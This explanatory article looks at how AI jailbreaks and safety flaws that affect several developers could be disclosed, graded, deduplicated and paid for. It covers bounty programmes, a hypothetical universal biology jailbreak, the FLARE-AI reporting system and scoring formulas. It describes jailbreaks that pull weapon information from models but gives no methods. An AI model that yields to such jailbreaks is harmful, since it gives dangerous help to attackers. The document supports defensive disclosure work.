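HackerOne's figures suggest the opposite. The number of its programmes that include AI products has doubled in two years, and valid reports of AI flaws have risen by 222%, according to Sprague, who also has a commercial interest. If both figures cover the same period, each programme now receives about 60% more of these reports on average. The increase could come from more people looking for flaws, better tools or more flawed products. Many of the reports may concern ordinary security holes in AI products, which a web security specialist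 can find without knowing how to make a frontier model break its rules.

The pool can grow again if newcomers learn the work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even one studying a non-technical subject, could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan trains beginners and can invite its best performers to do paid testing for clients. Some of those people may then have less time for public contests, so Gray Swan's own recruiting could be part of the reason if fewer people enter them.

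## What platforms would need to share to test AI safety together

Some flaws are transferable, meaning they affect the models or products of more than one developer. In Gray Swan's replays, attacks that had beaten the strongest model often worked on the others too. If few people can test frontier models well, reporting the same flaw to three companies separately wastes their time. It is worse if they tell one company and the other two never hear about it.

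### One jailbreak, three developers

In another hypothetical case, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets dangerous biological information out of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She starts with OpenAI's private biology programme, which pays $50,000 but requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

The same method works on Claude. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, but she has to apply again through HackerOne, meet different conditions and accept a second set of secrecy terms. Neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to tell a second developer about the flaw (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). If Anthropic turns her down, she can still email its address for safety issues, with no promise of payment.

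Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, so a researcher who finds one has to use the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, the thumbs-down button produced no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method. The researcher may therefore receive one payment and sign one non-disclosure agreement, while at least one developer still doesn't know about the flaw.

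Barton-Cooper had a similar experience in October 2025. He emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one case, described by the person who sent the report, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. But the programme terms they quote support their main complaint.

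Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Much of the case for sharing jailbreaks depends on who is right. If one example lets three companies block a class of attacks, they should all want it, but they gain little if each can block only the exact wording.

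OpenAI could itself pass the jailbreak on to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement that lets members share such information. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though private exchanges would be hard for outsiders to see. Such sharing could also cost the researcher money, because Anthropic might treat her report as a duplicate if OpenAI had already told it about the jailbreak.

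Anthropic uses more open terms for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these more open terms to outside pressure, since a cyber jailbreak had reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model days after its launch.

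They want an independent clearing house to handle all such reports, so a researcher would submit each one only once. It would grade each jailbreak, warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and arrange payment and publication.

### A report that every company can use

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, already covers part of what platforms would need to share. Its developers began by comparing 12 existing forms and frameworks, which varied widely. The form from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven. A researcher who reported one flaw through the public forms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to complete 17 or 18 fields in total. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports.

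Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main AI developers, Bugcrowd and HackerOne. Reporters wanted a short form, but the people who receive reports wanted details that would help them reproduce a flaw. For example, they need to know whether the reporter reached a model through a website, a direct connection or another company's product, but most forms recorded only the model's name.

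The team's compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in total. For the biology jailbreak, the required part might look like this.

| Required field | What the researcher might enter |
|---|---|
| Reporter | A name or pseudonym |
| Affected systems | The three models and their versions |
| Type of flaw | A way around the models' safeguards |
| Description | What the method does and how often it works |
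| Impact | Possible physical harm to the public |
| Time | The date of the report |

Reporters indicate early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and their answers determine which other fields appear. This jailbreak has harmed nobody yet but would be useful to an attacker, so the system would treat it as a vulnerability. The optional fields include steps for reproducing the flaw, statistics on how often it works, and the reporter's plans for publication. Reporters can rate harm to individuals and to society separately, because a model that flatters people may do little damage in one conversation but a lot across millions.

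FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the models she named. She can choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators, and the system sends the report through automated connections or official email addresses. Developers can get the full technical details while incident databases get only what is safe to publish. She can also download the report and send it herself, and by default the system keeps no copy.

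Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before. They found some terms ambiguous and needed an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer, so the team made changes. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more fixes. Several organisations have promised to connect to the system, but a company that receives a well-formatted report can still reject it as out of scope. Google, for example, would receive the biology jailbreak but would have no duty to act on it.

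### Agreeing on what counts as a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed a way to settle such disagreements. (Ghosh later worked on FLARE-AI.) It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. A spam filter will always miss some spam, so one missed email gives its developer little information. But an easy way to get any email past the filter is a flaw worth reporting.

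Under this definition, developers have to state what each model is for. Cattell and colleagues propose that they do this in an extended model card, a public document that describes a model's uses and limits. If many people started using the model for something the card didn't mention, such as medical advice, the scope would expand to include it. Software would check whether reported behaviour is reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Organisers tested parts of the scheme at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and a panel ruled on disagreements.

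The three developers could still write different cards. One might sell a model to biologists and allow it to give answers that another company's chatbot should refuse, so the same answer would be a flaw in one product but not in the other. A shared programme would need a minimum list of things that no member's public model should do. Members would probably agree on this list more easily for weapons than for bias or bad advice.

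The companies would also need a common measure of severity. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. Anthropic said it wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a version for the whole industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum's scale has four scores from zero to three:

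- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The first score matters most and limits how far the others can move the final rating. A jailbreak that helps someone overload a website scores zero for capability gain if criminals can already buy the same service cheaply. The baseline moves as models and other tools improve, so the same jailbreak might score lower in 2028 than in 2026.

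The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. The scale covers cyberattacks, so it wouldn't apply to the biology jailbreak. The same jailbreak may also deserve different scores on three models, because breaking a highly capable model gives an attacker more than breaking a weak one. A common scale also doesn't stop companies from grading themselves leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and having companies publish how often they overrule the expert.

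### Recognising duplicates without sharing the details

If somebody else reports the same jailbreak to Anthropic a week later, the three companies need to know that it is a duplicate, but they may not want to share working attacks with one another to find out.

One option is a hash, a short code that software computes from a text. Identical texts always produce the same code, but working out a long, unpredictable text from its code is practically impossible. Two companies could compare hashes to check whether they hold the same report. But changing even one comma produces a completely different hash, so this would miss almost every duplicate jailbreak. Hashes are more useful for proving who was first. A researcher who files a hash of her report on the day she finishes it can later show that she had it then, without having revealed it to anyone.

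Researchers who advised the FLARE-AI team worried that slightly reworded reports could flood the system, and suggested comparing reports by meaning. Software can do this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But these lists can reveal a good deal about the original text, so companies couldn't exchange them as freely as hashes.

A clearing house could instead hold the full reports and tell companies only whether two of them match. It could check whether both attacks work on the same models and the same questions, or whether a fix for one also stops the other. The answer may still differ between companies. If one company's filter stops both attacks and another company's filter stops only one, the attacks count as one flaw at the first company and two at the second. A programme that pays once per flaw would need a rule for such cases.

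### Publication dates and legal protection

Suppose the three companies need 10, 30 and 120 days to block the jailbreak. If the researcher has to wait for all of them, the slowest company sets the publication date and has little reason to hurry. If everyone agrees on 90 days, the slowest company's users are at risk from the published jailbreak for 30 days. Security researchers have traditionally accepted that risk and waited a few months at most, because a deadline gives companies a reason to act.

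A disclosure deadline would do less damage if researchers left the method out of what they published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, promises in its disclosure policy to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which must be reproducible, open to serious misuse and fixable. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities but puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A shared disclosure timetable could make a similar distinction, because delay helps when a company can use the time to fix the flaw. If no fix exists, delay mostly keeps users from learning about the problem.

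Testers also need legal protection from all three companies, because a promise from OpenAI not to sue doesn't bind Anthropic or Google. Asking a model for dangerous information normally breaks its developer's usage policy, and if a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme, its safe harbour may not cover them.

Companies wouldn't have to write legal terms from scratch. The disclose.io project's page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, offers a safe-harbour framework that lawyers have reviewed and any organisation can adopt. To protect a researcher who finds a jailbreak that affects several developers, a common version would have to rule out account bans as well as lawsuits, and let her report the jailbreak to every affected developer, regardless of any agreement she had signed with the first.

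The companies could not promise her protection from prosecutors or from businesses outside the agreement. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test its agents' connections to third-party tools to follow the third parties' terms, according to Help Net Security. Child sexual abuse material raises the most serious legal problem, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore has an early question about it, blocks any report that involves it and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

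### A reputation that researchers can take with them

A researcher with a long record on HackerOne may have to start again on Bugcrowd. To avoid this, HackerOne could give her a digitally signed statement of how many reports she has sent, how many were accepted and how serious the accepted ones were. For private jailbreak bounties, the statement could give the number of successes without describing them. The best testers of AI models would then have evidence of work they can't discuss.

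Platforms would first have to score reports the same way. If one records a duplicate as a failure and another as neutral, equally skilled researchers will have different records. A company may also reject a true and useful AI safety report only because it falls outside the program's narrow scope, so a fair record would list those rejections separately from false reports.

Large platforms have little reason to make researchers' records portable, since those records help keep researchers from leaving. Smaller platforms would gain more from the change. AI developers are the platforms' customers and want access to more testers, so they might be able to require portable records from any platform that hosts their programmes.

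Portable records can also spread mistakes. If one platform wrongly accuses someone of misconduct, she could lose access to all of them, so the system would need an appeals process and expiry dates for old entries. A minimum score shared by every platform could hurt newcomers. Shared records could also reveal who reporters are. FLARE-AI replaces reporters' identifiers with hashes, so recipients can link two reports from one person without learning her name. But somebody with a list of researchers' email addresses could hash each one and look for a match, unless the system also mixes in a secret key.

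Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearing house vet everyone who submits a jailbreak. If developers accepted its decisions, one check would replace the separate applications to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who should pay for a shared flaw

Suppose it takes a $30,000 reward to get someone to look for this jailbreak, and each of the three companies gains $20,000 from learning about it. Together they gain $60,000, so the reward is worth paying. Whether anyone pays it depends on the rule. The table shows what each company gains after paying its share of the reward, if all three follow the rule.

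| Rule | Company that receives the report | Each of the other two | How a company could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company pays | Loses $10,000 | Gains $20,000 | Let someone else run the bounty |
| Equal split | Gains $10,000 | Gains $10,000 | Deny that its model is affected |
| Pooled fund | Gains $10,000 | Gains $10,000 | Stay out of the fund |

If the first company pays and then shares the report, it spends $30,000 for a benefit of $20,000. Each company would rather wait for another to pay, and the researcher may never start. More generally, suppose a flaw affects *n* companies, each of which gains *b* from hearing about it, and the reward is *R*. Paying is worthwhile for the group if

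n × b > R

but a company acting alone will pay only if

b > R

With three companies and a $30,000 reward, this rule fails for any flaw worth between $10,000 and $30,000 to each of them.

An equal split costs each company $10,000. But once all three have seen the report, one of them can save its share by claiming that the jailbreak doesn't work on its model. The other two then pay $15,000 each and gain only $5,000, while the third keeps the full $20,000. If a second company makes the same claim, the last one pays the full $30,000 and ends up losing $10,000. To prevent this, an independent tester would have to decide which models the flaw affects.

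With a pooled fund, companies pay before anyone knows whose models will break. If they expect four such flaws a year, each contributes $40,000, and no company saves money by denying a flaw. A fourth developer may still prefer to stay out and wait for published findings. The fund could refuse to warn it, but that would harm that developer's users. Careful and careless developers would also pay the same amount. Charging more to those with more flaws would correct this, but it would again give them a reason to deny flaws.

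Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal is closest to the pooled fund, since the participating developers would finance the clearing house's bounty. The main advantage for the researcher is that her reward wouldn't depend on which company she told first. She would give up the chance of three separate rewards, but the present agreements may already rule that out.

Some buyers already give credit for transferability. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10 for the bounty programme's jailbreaks:

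score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30T + 0.30F)

*V* is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of models, *T* is the share of topics it works on, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three topics, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. If it affected only one vendor, with the other values unchanged, it would score 5.95. A clearing house could use a similar rule to pay more for flaws that put more companies' users at risk.

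### What governments and platforms have said

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute raised the problem of transferable attacks in a joint post in September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, they drew partly on the institute's experience of judging Gray Swan's 2025 contest. They broadly welcomed bounties and disclosure programmes for "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks and agent hijacking, but warned that triage could take a lot of work and that running a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

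Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists advice for developers and unresolved questions. The advice is to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track, for example with unique IDs. The questions include what incentives to offer, how to fix the weaknesses people find, and how to judge severity without knowing where customers will use a model. Others are how open programmes should be and whether organisations could work together on attacks that transfer across models and programmes.

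Intigriti, a bounty platform, answered the questions about openness and incentives in March 2026. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) says programmes can be open to the public, to everyone registered on a platform, to applicants or by invitation only. Parsons thinks private programmes may suit a field with few experts, but many researchers learn their skills in public ones. He therefore suggests public programmes with a narrow scope, which can also help companies find people for private work. The NCSC had suggested a similar mixture, open to anyone but with extra access for trusted testers.

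On incentives, Parsons recommends extra rewards for the worst outcomes, campaigns on risky features, and prompt explanations of decisions. He admits that nobody has yet established what safeguard testing is worth. As Intigriti's chief operating officer, he has an interest in companies running more programmes of any kind. His advice would help one company run its own programme, but he doesn't address attacks that transfer between companies.

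In the EU, developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final text encourages developers to work together on security and still requires independent external evaluation, despite earlier talk of dropping that requirement.

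Signatories must also report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody may not count as a serious incident. Even if it did, reporting it to a regulator would not by itself warn the other two developers. FLARE-AI would not handle the report to regulators, because it does not format reports for the EU's AI Office or other authorities.

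### Objections to sharing

A shared system might leak the attacks it is meant to stop. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report before the companies fix the flaw, the risk of a leak is about 3% with three recipients and about 26% with 30. The clearing house should therefore send the working method only to affected developers and give others a summary. FLARE-AI avoids creating a central target for thieves by not storing reports. But a clearing house would need to keep some records, and protect them well, to recognise duplicates or publish statistics.

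Competition law could also be an obstacle, because rival companies that set a common reward might appear to be agreeing to hold down researchers' pay. Companies could reduce that risk by letting an independent body set the fund's rewards and leaving each member free to pay more. They could also share only information about flaws and fixes, not product plans or prices. Whether that would satisfy regulators would depend on the country and the details, so the companies would do well to ask them first.

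Companies may want to protect commercial secrets such as unreleased models and the design of their filters, but they could usually share an attack without revealing how they stopped it. Legal liability may worry them more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of a risk could later help people sue it for negligence. A clearing house would add to this risk, since it could prove when each developer received a warning. The public benefits when companies can't ignore reports, but losing that option gives companies a reason not to join. Lawmakers could change the incentive by making membership compulsory, or by giving some protection to companies that act promptly on what they learn.

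A single clearing house could fail, or become too close to the developers that fund it. If it wrongly rejected a report, all its members might ignore the flaw. Researchers would therefore still need a way to report directly to each developer, and more than one organisation could accept reports in the same format. The CERT Coordination Center, now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has been a clearing house for software flaws since 1988. It takes reports, coordinates fixes among affected companies and publishes advisories, so no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely. FLARE-AI can already route reports to the centre, so AI developers could try sharing a few flaws through it before they pay for a new institution.
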